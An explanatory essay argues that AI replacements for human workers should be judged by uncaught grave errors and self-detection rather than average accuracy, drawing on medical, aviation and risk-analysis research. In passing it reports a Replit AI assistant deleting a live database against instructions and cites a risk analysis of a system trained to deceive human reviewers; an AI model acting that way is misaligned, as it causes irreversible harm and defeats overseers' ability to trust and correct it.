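# Judging whether AI should replace a person by grave errors and self-detection, not average accuracy

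## Why the more accurate system can do more harm

Hospitals, law firms and companies now give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that people used to do, such as sorting patients by urgency or answering customers' complaints. A system can make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces and still hurt more people, if its mistakes are worse or less likely to be noticed before they do damage. Average accuracy, the share of cases handled correctly, is an obvious way to compare the two, but it counts every error the same. By that measure, a system that is right in 97 cases out of 100 beats a person who is right in 95, even if the system's three errors do more harm than the person's five.

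A better test of a replacement is how many uncaught grave errors it makes compared with the person. An error's severity is how much harm it would do if nobody stopped it, and a grave error is one in the top grade of whatever severity scale is in use, such as an error that could kill, ruin or wrongly imprison someone. Grave errors are usually rare and make up the tail, the most harmful end of the range of errors. A grave error is uncaught when neither the person or system that made it nor any later check stops it in time.

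The last term the test needs is self-detection, which means noticing one's own error and flagging, correcting or escalating it (handing the case to a person) before it does harm. For example, a nurse might write down ten times the right dose, then look at the chart again and cross the dose out. The nurse made a grave error but detected it before it harmed the patient.

### An invented example

Suppose a person and a machine each handle the same 10,000 cases. All the figures here are made up. A minor error does one unit of harm and a grave one does 1,000. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that nobody catches minor errors and no supervisor checks the work afterwards.

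| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 490 | 270 |
| Grave errors | 10 | 30 |
| Grave errors noticed in time | 6 | 3 |
| Uncaught grave errors | 4 | 27 |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| Units of harm | 4,490 | 27,270 |

The machine makes 200 fewer errors and does about six times the harm. The formula behind the bottom row is:

harm = the sum, over severity grades, of (number of errors × share uncaught × cost of one error)

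The person's total is (490 × 1 × 1) + (10 × 0.4 × 1,000) = 4,490, and the machine's is (270 × 1 × 1) + (30 × 0.9 × 1,000) = 27,270.

The machine makes more grave errors than the person and detects a smaller share of them, and either difference alone would make it more harmful. If it detected six in ten of its grave errors, as the person does, 12 would still get through and the harm would be 12,270. If it made only ten grave errors but still missed nine of them, the harm would be 9,270. To match the person through self-detection alone, it would have to detect 26 of its 30 grave errors.

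The harm value of 1,000 for a grave error is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on it. The two totals are equal when a grave error is about 9.6 times as harmful as a minor one, and the person does less harm at any higher ratio. At lower ratios the machine does less harm, because grave errors are then not bad enough to outweigh its smaller number of mistakes. The conclusion also depends on which person's figures are in the left-hand column, since a more careless person could do more harm than the same machine.

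The share of errors that go uncaught depends on the workplace as well as the worker. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that institutions have built their safeguards around the mistakes people commonly make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. If a machine makes different kinds of mistakes, such checks may miss them. An employer therefore cannot assume that the supervisor who caught a clerk's worst errors will catch the machine's.

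People owe much of their good record to correcting their mistakes. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 forum post, gave a rough estimate of one fatal mistake in ten billion driving decisions, based on the US rate of about one traffic death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions a mile. One commenter objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because they can fix most wrong decisions with another decision. The objection is sound. Drivers make many errors but catch nearly all of them, which explains the low death rate better than the post's arithmetic does.

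### What an accuracy figure takes for granted

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that scoring systems that give yes-or-no answers by accuracy assumes a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Flores and colleagues give each false alarm a weight of c and each miss a weight of 1 − c, then average the total over all cases. Accuracy equals one minus twice that average only when c is one half. In criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Yet when Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, they found that accuracy was the most common way to score such systems at two of the three.

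Their correction covers only part of the problem, because it weighs one kind of error against another but treats all errors of the same kind as equally serious. A missed fracture in a toe and a missed fracture in the neck both count as misses, so errors also have to be graded by severity to distinguish them.

A second difficulty is that easy cases are usually the most numerous. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) used in auditing, with a mean accuracy of 87%, may be dependable on routine bank reconciliations but fail unpredictably on the complicated files, where the money is at risk. The 87% is their illustration, not a measurement, and most of them work for a company in this line of business. But simple arithmetic supports their point, because if nine files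 in ten are simple, a system can fail half of the difficult ones and lose only five percentage points of accuracy.

In real systems, accuracy and the severity of errors seem to diverge often, though not always. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured both accuracy and high-risk errors on medical questions. When the models answered from memory, Google's Gemma-4-31B was more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B (86.9% against 79.9%) and made fewer high-risk errors (5.0% against 8.0%). With documents retrieved by a search, Gemma was still more accurate (86.5% against 84.0%) but made more high-risk errors (6.5% against 5.5%), though a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a broader comparison of 21 language models, found that error rate accounted for little more than a third of the variation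 in how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe, so accuracy is only a weak guide to a model's most severe errors.

### Risk as likelihood and consequence

Engineers worked on the same problem decades ago. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible mishap becomes a triplet of scenario, probability and damage. Kaplan and Garrick treat the risk as the whole curve an analyst gets by sorting the triplets by damage and plotting, for each level, the probability of at least that much damage.

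Drawn this way, the curves for the invented person and machine cross. At the mild end, which is the only part an accuracy figure describes, the machine is safer, because the chance that a case ends in some uncaught error is 4.94% for the person and 2.97% for the machine. At the grave end the person is safer, with a chance of 4 in 10,000 compared with 27 in 10,000 for the machine.

Kaplan and Garrick also made an early version of the point about noticing errors. They count awareness itself as a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less of a risk to a driver who knows it is around the corner. The hole is an outside danger, whereas self-detection concerns the worker's own mistake, but in both cases awareness lowers the risk by leaving time to act.

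Later writers have often associated Kaplan and Garrick's paper with a formula it rejects. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that average success rates do not distinguish a harmless formatting slip from the deletion of files, and they cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions. For their safety score, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, and they credit this method to Kaplan and Garrick. But Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they prefer "probability and consequence".

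Rabanser and colleagues guard against the danger in another way, by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare catastrophe. But they count a high-severity breach as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. With that weighting, the machine in the invented example would be rated less harmful than the person, with 378 units of harm to the person's 506.

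### Failure mode and effects analysis

The formula's three factors closely resemble those in failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to find out how a system might fail before it does. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) required contractors to list every way each part could fail and to grade each failure by its worst potential consequence. The four grades ran from catastrophic, meaning a possible death or the loss of an aircraft or ship, down to minor, meaning an unscheduled repair. Contractors had to deal with the top two grades first. They also had to record how an operator would discover each failure. If the operator had no way to discover it, they had to work out whether a second failure, combined with the hidden one, could cause a disaster. The standard did not apply to software.

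In the version now common in hospitals and factories, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, with higher detection scores for failures that are harder to spot. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen*, a hospital team's study of how tissue samples are handled during operations, defines detectability as the likelihood of finding a failure before it reaches the next step or causes harm, which is almost the same as the share caught in the harm formula.

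The method applies fairly easily to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses it on a system whose training has rewarded outputs that trick human reviewers. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low, and the chance of detection as extremely low because a successful deception is not obvious. Boston and colleagues replace detection with exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads. This suits their purpose of sorting failures that a monitor has already found. But in a decision about replacing a person, leaving out detection would ignore one of the two ways the person in the example outperforms the machine.

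Multiplying scores has a flaw that the harm formula should avoid. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that scores out of ten give only an order. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so products of such scores mean little. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection gets 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8, although the second may maim someone. The car industry replaced the multiplied number in its handbook with look-up tables in 2019, according to *How to Perform FMEA* by the trade guide Reliamag. The harm formula multiplies counts, shares and costs, for which "twice as much" has a meaning. The cost of a grave error is still a judgement, but people can see it and argue about it.

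Shebl and colleagues also found that a list of possible errors can leave out a frequent one, which can happen with any such list, including one for an AI system. Two hospital teams used the method on a pair of antibiotics, and neither team listed omitted doses, which accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' own records.

### The case for averages

The strongest opponents of the argument so far point out that the harm formula is itself an average. Over 10,000 cases, the person does an average of 0.449 units of harm per case and the machine 2.727. Statisticians call this expected cost, and *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines it as a generalisation of the error rate that allows some errors to be worse than others. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that it is superior to the alternative metrics in common use and adaptable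 to any application. Flores and colleagues criticise accuracy but also end up with an expected value. On this view, the problem with accuracy is that it counts a misplaced comma and a fatal dose as one error each, and an average is adequate once the errors are weighted correctly.

Most of this is right. Expected cost ranks the person and the machine correctly, and it can also account for self-detection if whoever sets the costs gives an escalated case a different cost from an error that goes through. When errors are about equally bad, plain accuracy gives the same ranking with far less work.

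How far to rely on a single number is still disputed. Four events account for 4,000 of the person's 4,490 units. If the person had failed to notice one more of the same ten grave errors, the total would have risen by 22% while accuracy stayed at 95%. An average that rests on so few events can be very uncertain even if it is right in principle, and published figures often do not show that uncertainty. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary.

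Kaplan and Garrick accepted that a decision-maker could reduce the curve to one expected value, but warned that this loses a great deal of information. The loss matters most to people who would limit grave errors regardless of the total harm. Defenders of expected value can reply that these people have given grave errors too little weight, but that reply works only if they accept that preventing enough minor errors could make up for one more death.

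## Choosing the human standard for comparison

The machine in the invented example did more harm than the person partly because the person was careful. Real workforces include careful and careless people, and colleagues often check their work. An evaluator therefore has to choose a human standard before comparing errors. This standard is the person, team or lack of any service that the AI system has to beat.

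Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten people each handle 10,000 cases. Nine of them each let four grave errors through, like the person in the example, and the tenth lets 100 through. The machine is the improved version from the example, which detects six in ten of its grave errors and lets 12 through.

| Human standard | Uncaught grave errors, or untreated emergencies, per 10,000 cases | Is the machine, with 12, safer? |
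|---|---|---|
| A careful worker | 4 | No |
| The average of all ten workers | 13.6 | Yes, slightly |
| The careless worker | 100 | Yes |
| A careful worker plus a supervisor who catches half of what is left | 2 | No |
| Nobody, where 200 cases are emergencies | 200 | Yes |

The machine is safer than the average worker but more dangerous than nine of the ten. Replacing all ten would reduce uncaught grave errors from 136 to 120, while replacing only the careless one would reduce them to 48. The average is therefore a fair standard for replacing a whole workforce, but an employer who looks only at the average can miss a much better option.

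### Average people and people at their best

Nielsen, an expert on how people use software, argues in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* that an AI system only has to outperform the person who is available, who will on average be an average person. He proposes scoring the system and the people who normally do the task on the same suitable measure. The system passes if it beats the people's mean, because he thinks what matters is "the average outcome, not the outliers". He thinks it is a mistake to demand perfection or to compare AI with the world's best expert, because most people will never have access to that expert.

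Nielsen's main example is self-driving cars. The insurer Swiss Re found 0.08 injury claims per million miles for Waymo's cars and 1.09 for human drivers, a reduction of 93%. Nielsen assumes that deaths would fall by the same proportion, which would save almost 40,000 lives a year in the United States, though he admits that the injury figures may not carry over to deaths. Deaths are rare, and Waymo's cars had driven only 39 million miles, so the data provided little evidence for this assumption. At the US rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would probably not have killed anyone over that distance either.

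Nielsen's test can account for grave errors, since an evaluator can choose uncaught grave errors as the measure. Its bigger weakness is that it compares AI with "unaided" people, and people in dangerous jobs seldom work unaided.

*Humans are very reliable agents*, the forum post with the rough estimate for driving decisions, sets a much higher bar. It argues that benchmarks measure average performance, whereas a machine that drives or operates on patients has to match people's worst-case record. For example, cosmetic surgery kills about one healthy patient in 300,000. If each operation gives the surgeon 200 chances to kill the patient, the surgeon makes a fatal error about once in 60 million chances. The 200 is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it. The death rate per operation does not depend on that guess and is a reasonable bar for a robot surgeon.

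Commenters on the post disagreed about which driver a self-driving car should have to match. One pointed out that the national death rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting, and wanted the standard to be a well-rested, attentive driver. Another replied that the mean is the right standard, because robots that replaced all drivers would replace the drunk ones too. For a robotaxi, this commenter suggested the average taxi driver, who is probably sober, but added that cheap rides might also replace some trips by drunk or tired drivers. The reply is mostly right, because the effect of a replacement depends on who stops doing the work. But if an employer could have well-rested workers by changing the shifts, the machine should have to beat those workers.

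In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) similarly compare medical AI with the best person reasonably available. This standard excludes both the top diagnostician who cannot see every patient and the weak clinician who would make almost any system look good. They expect that it will often be whoever did the job before the system took over.

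Nielsen notes that in poor countries, especially in remote areas, there may be nobody available to do the job. A system could do a lot of good there even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a city hospital. But it could also do more harm than no treatment, since a wrong treatment can injure someone who would have recovered without it. A hospital that already employs a nurse cannot justify replacing the nurse by showing that the system is better than having no nurse.

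### Whether AI may meet a lower standard

Philosophers disagree about whether to hold AI to the same standards as people. Most of this "double standard" debate has been about transparency, or whether an AI system must explain its decisions better than a person would. Mainz and colleagues extend it to accuracy and argue that speed and cost can justify using a medical system that is less accurate than doctors, even if it makes decisions about deadly diseases on its own.

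They illustrate the value of speed with an invented example about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that becomes deadlier with every hour of delay. Doctors assess 100 patients and get 90 right, with five missed cases and five false alarms. But they diagnose late, so ten correctly diagnosed patients die, as do the five they missed. An AI system assesses the patients earlier but gets only 80 right, with ten missed cases and ten false alarms. Every patient it correctly diagnoses with sepsis survives, so even if all ten missed patients die, there are ten deaths instead of 15. The false alarms do little harm because antibiotics and fluids are fairly safe for the individual patient.

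The standard that Mainz and colleagues present as lower for AI is lower only in terms of accuracy. If a diagnosis that comes too late to save the patient counts as a grave error, the doctors made 15 uncaught grave errors and the system made ten. The system then does better than the doctors by the same standard, and the example is another case where comparing accuracy obscures the difference in uncaught grave errors.

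The argument from cost does support a lower standard. A hospital that used a slightly less accurate but much cheaper system could spend the savings on treating other patients. Mainz and colleagues accept that this reasoning has limits, and say it may never be permissible to let even a few people die so that millions have slightly milder headaches. They also note that many philosophers would object to a cheaper, less accurate test for stomach cancer if the savings paid for better treatment of broken ankles. The same disagreement separates supporters of expected cost from people who would limit grave errors regardless of the total. The argument is more convincing when the savings go to patients with a more serious disease, and it fails if the hospital does not spend them on patients.

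The absurdity of AI's mistakes is not in itself a reason to hold it to a higher standard. One commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* objected that people blame machines for errors no human would make but give them no credit for avoiding errors humans do make. The objection is fair if absurd errors are as easy to catch as ordinary ones. If they are harder to catch, the harm formula already accounts for that, so machines don't need a special rule.

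### How often people make grave errors

People make many grave errors, at least in medicine. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The researchers counted new cases of major vascular diseases, infections and cancers, including 15 specific diseases such as stroke and lung cancer. They multiplied these counts by published rates of missed or late diagnosis and of serious harm, then scaled up to cover all other diseases. On average, about 11% of patients with one of these dangerous conditions had a missed or late diagnosis, and 4.4% suffered serious harm from it. With more cautious assumptions, the total fell to 549,000. None of these figures includes harm from false alarms or unnecessary treatment.

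The 795,000 figure counts only people whose misdiagnosis did lasting damage before anyone corrected it. It leaves out errors that a nurse or a second doctor caught in time. Comparing it with a system's raw answers to written test cases would therefore be unfair, because the comparison would include all of the machine's errors but only the human errors that nobody caught in time.

The human standard also varies by disease. In *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*, a news article, Newman-Toker says that doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes, and that Americans have roughly a million of each every year. A system that missed 8% of both would miss fewer cases overall than doctors do, 160,000 a year instead of 190,000, but it would miss 80,000 heart attacks where doctors miss 15,000. A hospital would do better to use it for strokes and leave heart attacks to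 the doctors.

Most diagnostic errors do not cause major harm. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in the care of 52 of 347 hospital patients (15%), five of whom suffered major harm. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites much lower figures for British primary care, where there are 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year, around 60% of them due to diagnostic error. The rates differ so much partly because the American estimate concerns people with a dangerous disease, whereas the British one covers all patients, including those who were never ill. An evaluator has to test the AI on the same kind of patients as the clinicians.

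### What people notice in their own work

Doctors are not very good at telling when their diagnoses are wrong. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, newly trained doctors diagnosed easy and difficult cases. Their accuracy fell from 65% on the easy cases to 40% on the difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. Their calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and how often someone is right) was poor on the difficult cases, where confident interns were hardly more accurate than unsure ones and feedback did not help. Fully qualified doctors also tend to be almost as confident on difficult cases as on easy ones.

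Doctors seem to sense when a case is difficult. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, hospital doctors in training rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and put more effort into them. Yet they wanted to consult extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-detection requires doctors both to sense difficulty and to act on it.

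People are better at noticing an error when it has a visible result. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes an experiment by Rizzo and colleagues in which 16 people solved problems with a database. They noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. In one version of the task, they missed about 5% of their slips and memory lapses (errors in carrying out a correct plan) and 32% of the errors that came from reasoning badly about an unfamiliar problem. In the other version, the rates were similar, at 16% and 18%.

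Self-detection rates can also look high because of how researchers collect errors. Alexander reports that when Sellen asked 75 people to record their everyday mistakes, someone else had to point out only about 16% of the mistakes. But people cannot record mistakes they never discover. When Barker had an observer watch nine nurses give out drugs, the observer counted 93 errors and the nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were omitted doses, which are easy to miss because nothing happens to draw attention to them.

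Alexander's own study used reports of aviation incidents, most of which pilots had submitted in confidence. She could tell who had noticed the error in 224 cases. The pilot who made the error noticed it in 24% of them, the other pilot in 19%, air traffic control in 53% and ground staff in the rest. These figures probably understate self-detection, because pilots have no reason to report a wrong switch setting that they fix a second later. But they also show why some errors need another person to notice them. A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude is doing what he or she intended. The controller knows the correct altitude and can see that the plane is not there.

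*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises more than 4,500 ordinary airline flights on which observers in the cockpit recorded errors, including ones that pilots might not have reported. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of the flights and averaged about three per flight. They failed to notice or did not respond to about 45% of the errors, though they may have ignored some because they seemed harmless. About a quarter of all errors led to another error or put the plane in a less safe state, such as the wrong altitude. Flying is still very safe, so its safety cannot depend on pilots noticing every error.

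### What colleagues catch

Some of the most detailed figures on how often colleagues catch each other's errors come from two Boston hospitals in 1993. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates et al., 1995) traced 334 errors that had injured patients or could have done so. Doctors made 130 of them when ordering drugs, and colleagues intercepted 63 (48%) before they could do harm. Nurses caught 55 and pharmacists eight. Nurses made 126 of the errors when giving the drugs, but only two of these (2%) were intercepted. The nurse is the last person to handle the drug, so in most cases only the nurse can catch an error made at that point.

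The 48% measures what colleagues catch, not what doctors catch themselves, because investigators would probably not have learned of an order that a doctor quietly corrected. The figure also does not hold everywhere. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* examined 60 errors with chemotherapy, where an overdose can kill. Of these, 25 began with the doctor's prescription, including 18 overdoses, and all 25 reached the patient. Hospitals may have been less likely to investigate errors that someone caught early, which would make the sample unrepresentative. Even so, an evaluator should not assume that colleagues will catch half of the prescribing errors in every hospital.

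Colleagues can also fail to speak up. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) call cross-checking between pilots potentially "the last line of defense", but a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error in 31 of the 37 accidents covered by the US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that role, which may have made it harder for them to contradict a captain. Because the study covered only accidents, it cannot show how often a challenge prevented one. It does show that a team should get credit for the errors its members catch, not for having a second person present.

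### Replacing someone who checks other people's work

A test of how well a machine does a nurse's tasks would miss part of what the nurse contributes. In the Boston study, nurses made 86% of the 91 interceptions, or about 78. If the hospitals had replaced them with a machine that gave drugs but never questioned an order, those 78 errors would have gone through. The nurses also let through 124 of their own errors, so the machine would have to let through about 63% fewer of its own to make up the difference. A machine that halved the nurses' errors would do very well in a test of giving drugs, yet about 16 more errors would get through overall. This estimate is rough because it treats all the errors as equally serious and assumes that nobody else would have caught the 78.

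Errors cause a larger share of severe drug injuries than of milder ones. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), a companion paper on the same hospitals, classified 42% of life-threatening and serious injuries as preventable, compared with 18% of milder ones.

Some of this checking is so routine that a job description may not include it. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* found errors in 286 of 534 prescriptions, and 94% of the errors were missing information, such as how to give the drug or what to dilute it with. Somebody has to supply the missing detail or ask the doctor for it. If a machine guesses the detail instead, the doctor's minor error can become a grave one.

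A hospital could try to replace the lost check by having an AI system review the doctors' work. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that this helps only if the system and the doctor make mistakes on different cases. They also cite evidence that AI can be as deferential as a junior pilot. In 58 cases sampled from a trial, a model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first.

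Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals adopt a system, they measure the overlap between its errors and doctors' errors by having both diagnose the same cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model is wrong in 6%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases, so the model is a weaker check on the doctor than its accuracy suggests. Replacing the doctor with the model would still reduce the error rate from 9.5% to 7.5%. But if the hospital kept both, and a second doctor correctly settled every disagreement, the error rate could fall to 1.5%.

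## Grading errors by how much harm they do

Counting grave errors requires deciding which errors are grave. An evaluator who decides this after seeing the results can tilt the comparison towards the AI or the person, so the severity scale has to come first. The evaluator lists the ways the job can go wrong, defines each grade of severity with examples, has several experts grade errors independently and measures how far they agree. The evaluator then gives each grade a weight and checks whether other weights would change the verdict.

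### Listing the ways a job can go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for finding failures in advance, can also produce this list. A team from several professions maps the job step by step, then asks how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. This takes time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics in six months but completed eight assessments, and lack of time stopped seven of the others.

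The list should include errors of omission (leaving out something needed) as well as errors of commission (doing something harmful). Teams easily forget omissions. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied left out missed doses, and a senior doctor who read the teams' work noticed that they had also left out failures to check for allergies. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) notes that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, a test of AI medical advice.

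Incident records help fill such gaps, but they show how people fail. To cover AI errors, an evaluator can start from published lists, such as the 13 error types that Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) collected in *When Rubrics Fail* from research on medical language models. Their list includes invented evidence, which a hospital's records of nursing errors would probably not contain.

### Defining the grades

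Each grade needs a definition and some sample errors, called anchor examples, to show raters what belongs in it. The following invented scale is for a system that handles repeat prescriptions.

| Grade | Harm if nobody stops the error | Error of commission | Error of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Inconvenience | Sends the order to the wrong branch | Does not say when the drug will be ready |
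| Moderate | Injury that heals without a hospital stay | Renews a cream that gives the patient a rash | Leaves out the advice to take a pill with food |
| Serious | Hospital stay, then full recovery | Renews two drugs that together cause fainting | Does not order a blood test that is due |
| Grave | Death or permanent injury | Orders ten times the dose of a blood thinner | Does not pass on a message about chest pain |

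The scale measures potential harm, while many hospital scales partly measure actual harm. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 Korean nurses to grade nine incidents on a scale where any error that did not reach the patient was a "near miss". A fatal dose stopped by a pharmacist would therefore get the same grade as a trivial slip caught in time. This is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know how its patients fared, but using such grades in the harm formula would count detection twice, because the formula already multiplies each grade by the share of errors that go uncaught.

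Potential harm is harder to judge because raters have to imagine what would have happened. Shebl and colleagues found that teams predicting failures mostly scored their severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, while staff who reported similar incidents recorded minor harm or none. The teams may have assumed the worst, whereas the staff had seen how the patients fared. Both could be right, since an error that kills one patient in 50 may do nothing to the other 49. One solution is to grade an error by its worst reasonably likely outcome, then account for how often that outcome follows when calculating the expected harm. If an overdose would kill one patient in ten, its expected harm is a tenth of a death plus any lesser harm to the other patients.

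Whether the harm is reversible also affects the grade. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level scale from a US defence standard to grade the flaws of AI tests, and defines the top level as an immediate and irreversible loss. A reversible error leaves time for self-detection or a later check, but the harm can become permanent before anyone finds the error. A bank that wrongly freezes an account can unfreeze it the next day, but it may not be able to undo an eviction if the customer misses the rent. The evaluator should ask what harm would remain by the time someone would realistically find the error.

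### Why experts disagree about severity

Several experts should grade each error independently, without knowing whether a person or a machine made it. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* used a scale from 0 to 10 that needs at least three raters to be reliable. To save work, the researchers sorted 203 errors into 67 groups of similar ones and had the raters grade each group once.

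The share of cases on which raters agree can be misleading when harm is rare. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors reviewing records agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a patient had suffered avoidable harm. But they said "no" so often that they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. A common correction is the statistic kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

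A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The doctors' kappa was 0.12.

The nurses in Lee and colleagues' study agreed little on how severe the harm from an error would be, with a kappa of 0.21, although nearly all had received patient-safety training. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose "moderate harm", 66 chose "severe harm" and 103 chose the top grade, which covers errors that may contribute to a death. Such an error might only lead to a repeated test, or it might lead surgeons to operate on the wrong patient. The nurses also disagreed about whether harm would be permanent, with a kappa of 0.28, though 271 agreed that it would be after surgery on the wrong part of the body. These kappas probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the version used counts a difference of one grade as heavily as a difference of six. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban,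 2026) recommends Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic for ordered grades that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

People usually find it harder to agree on how severe an error is than on whether an answer is correct, because judging severity requires predicting harm, while the correct answer is often on record. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of experts re-scored AI answers that a first panel had already scored. The two panels' scores correlated at 0.60 for diagnosis and 0.50 for safety. Caban found a similar gap on a different subject when he and three AI models classified 55 research papers. They agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha of 0.83) but much less on questions that required judgement (0.37 to 0.54).

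Training can close the gap between agreement on severity and agreement on the type of error. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists graded the same patient records and discussed their differences until they reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on severity, compared with 0.77 on the type of error. A year later, both figures were at least 0.95. *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* is an exception to the pattern of lower agreement on severity. Its Dutch reviewers agreed slightly better on severity (0.63) than on whether a preventable injury had happened (0.58).

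Caban proposes a minimum agreement between raters of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to put a system into use. Untrained raters will rarely reach either threshold.

### What to do when raters disagree

When raters disagree about how serious an error is, they usually meet to agree on a score. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, members of a radiotherapy team first scored 34 possible failures separately. On half of them, their scores for severity, frequency or detectability differed by more than five points out of ten. They then met to settle the scores, and also dropped two failures and added four. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, reviewers rated cases a second time and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76, though they were judging the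 cause of harm, not its severity. People may give way to a senior colleague in a meeting, so the evaluator should report both the original ratings and the agreed ones.

Graders sometimes disagree because harm is vaguely defined. Farrow and colleagues inserted errors into AI answers and asked pairs of clinicians whether each error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The pairs agreed on 69% of the answers, and on 84% when the researchers left out four types of error, including overconfidence and invented evidence. Asking about diagnosis and treatment was a poor way to grade those four types, because they may affect how much a reader trusts an answer without changing the treatment.

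A panel whose members agree with each other may still be stricter than another panel. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, seven experts reached near-consensus on 42 of 47 drug errors, but their grades were similar to the original ones in only 25 cases. The experts mostly gave higher grades. The same people should therefore grade both a nurse's errors and a machine's, because with separate panels, such a difference in strictness would look like a difference in severity.

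If raters still disagree, the evaluator can calculate the harm twice, once with the higher grades and once with the lower ones. Using only the lower grades would remove every disputed grave error from the count.

### AI models as judges of severity

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use AI models to grade severity. Without a written scale, the models may barely agree. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two models grade the importance of details in medical notes, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. With a written scale it was 0.66, though that test used different models and different details. An outside clinician also applied the scale to 12 errors, and gave the same grade in nine cases and was one grade away in the other three.

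AI judges can also be consistently too lenient or too harsh. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. By contrast, the most common disagreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) was over replies that clinicians called best practice but the AI judge rated as potentially very harmful. Because the bias can go either way, no standard correction will work, and experts have to re-grade a sample for each new job. They also need to look beyond raw agreement. The AI grades in *MHSafeEval* (2026) matched people's verdicts on harmful counselling 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

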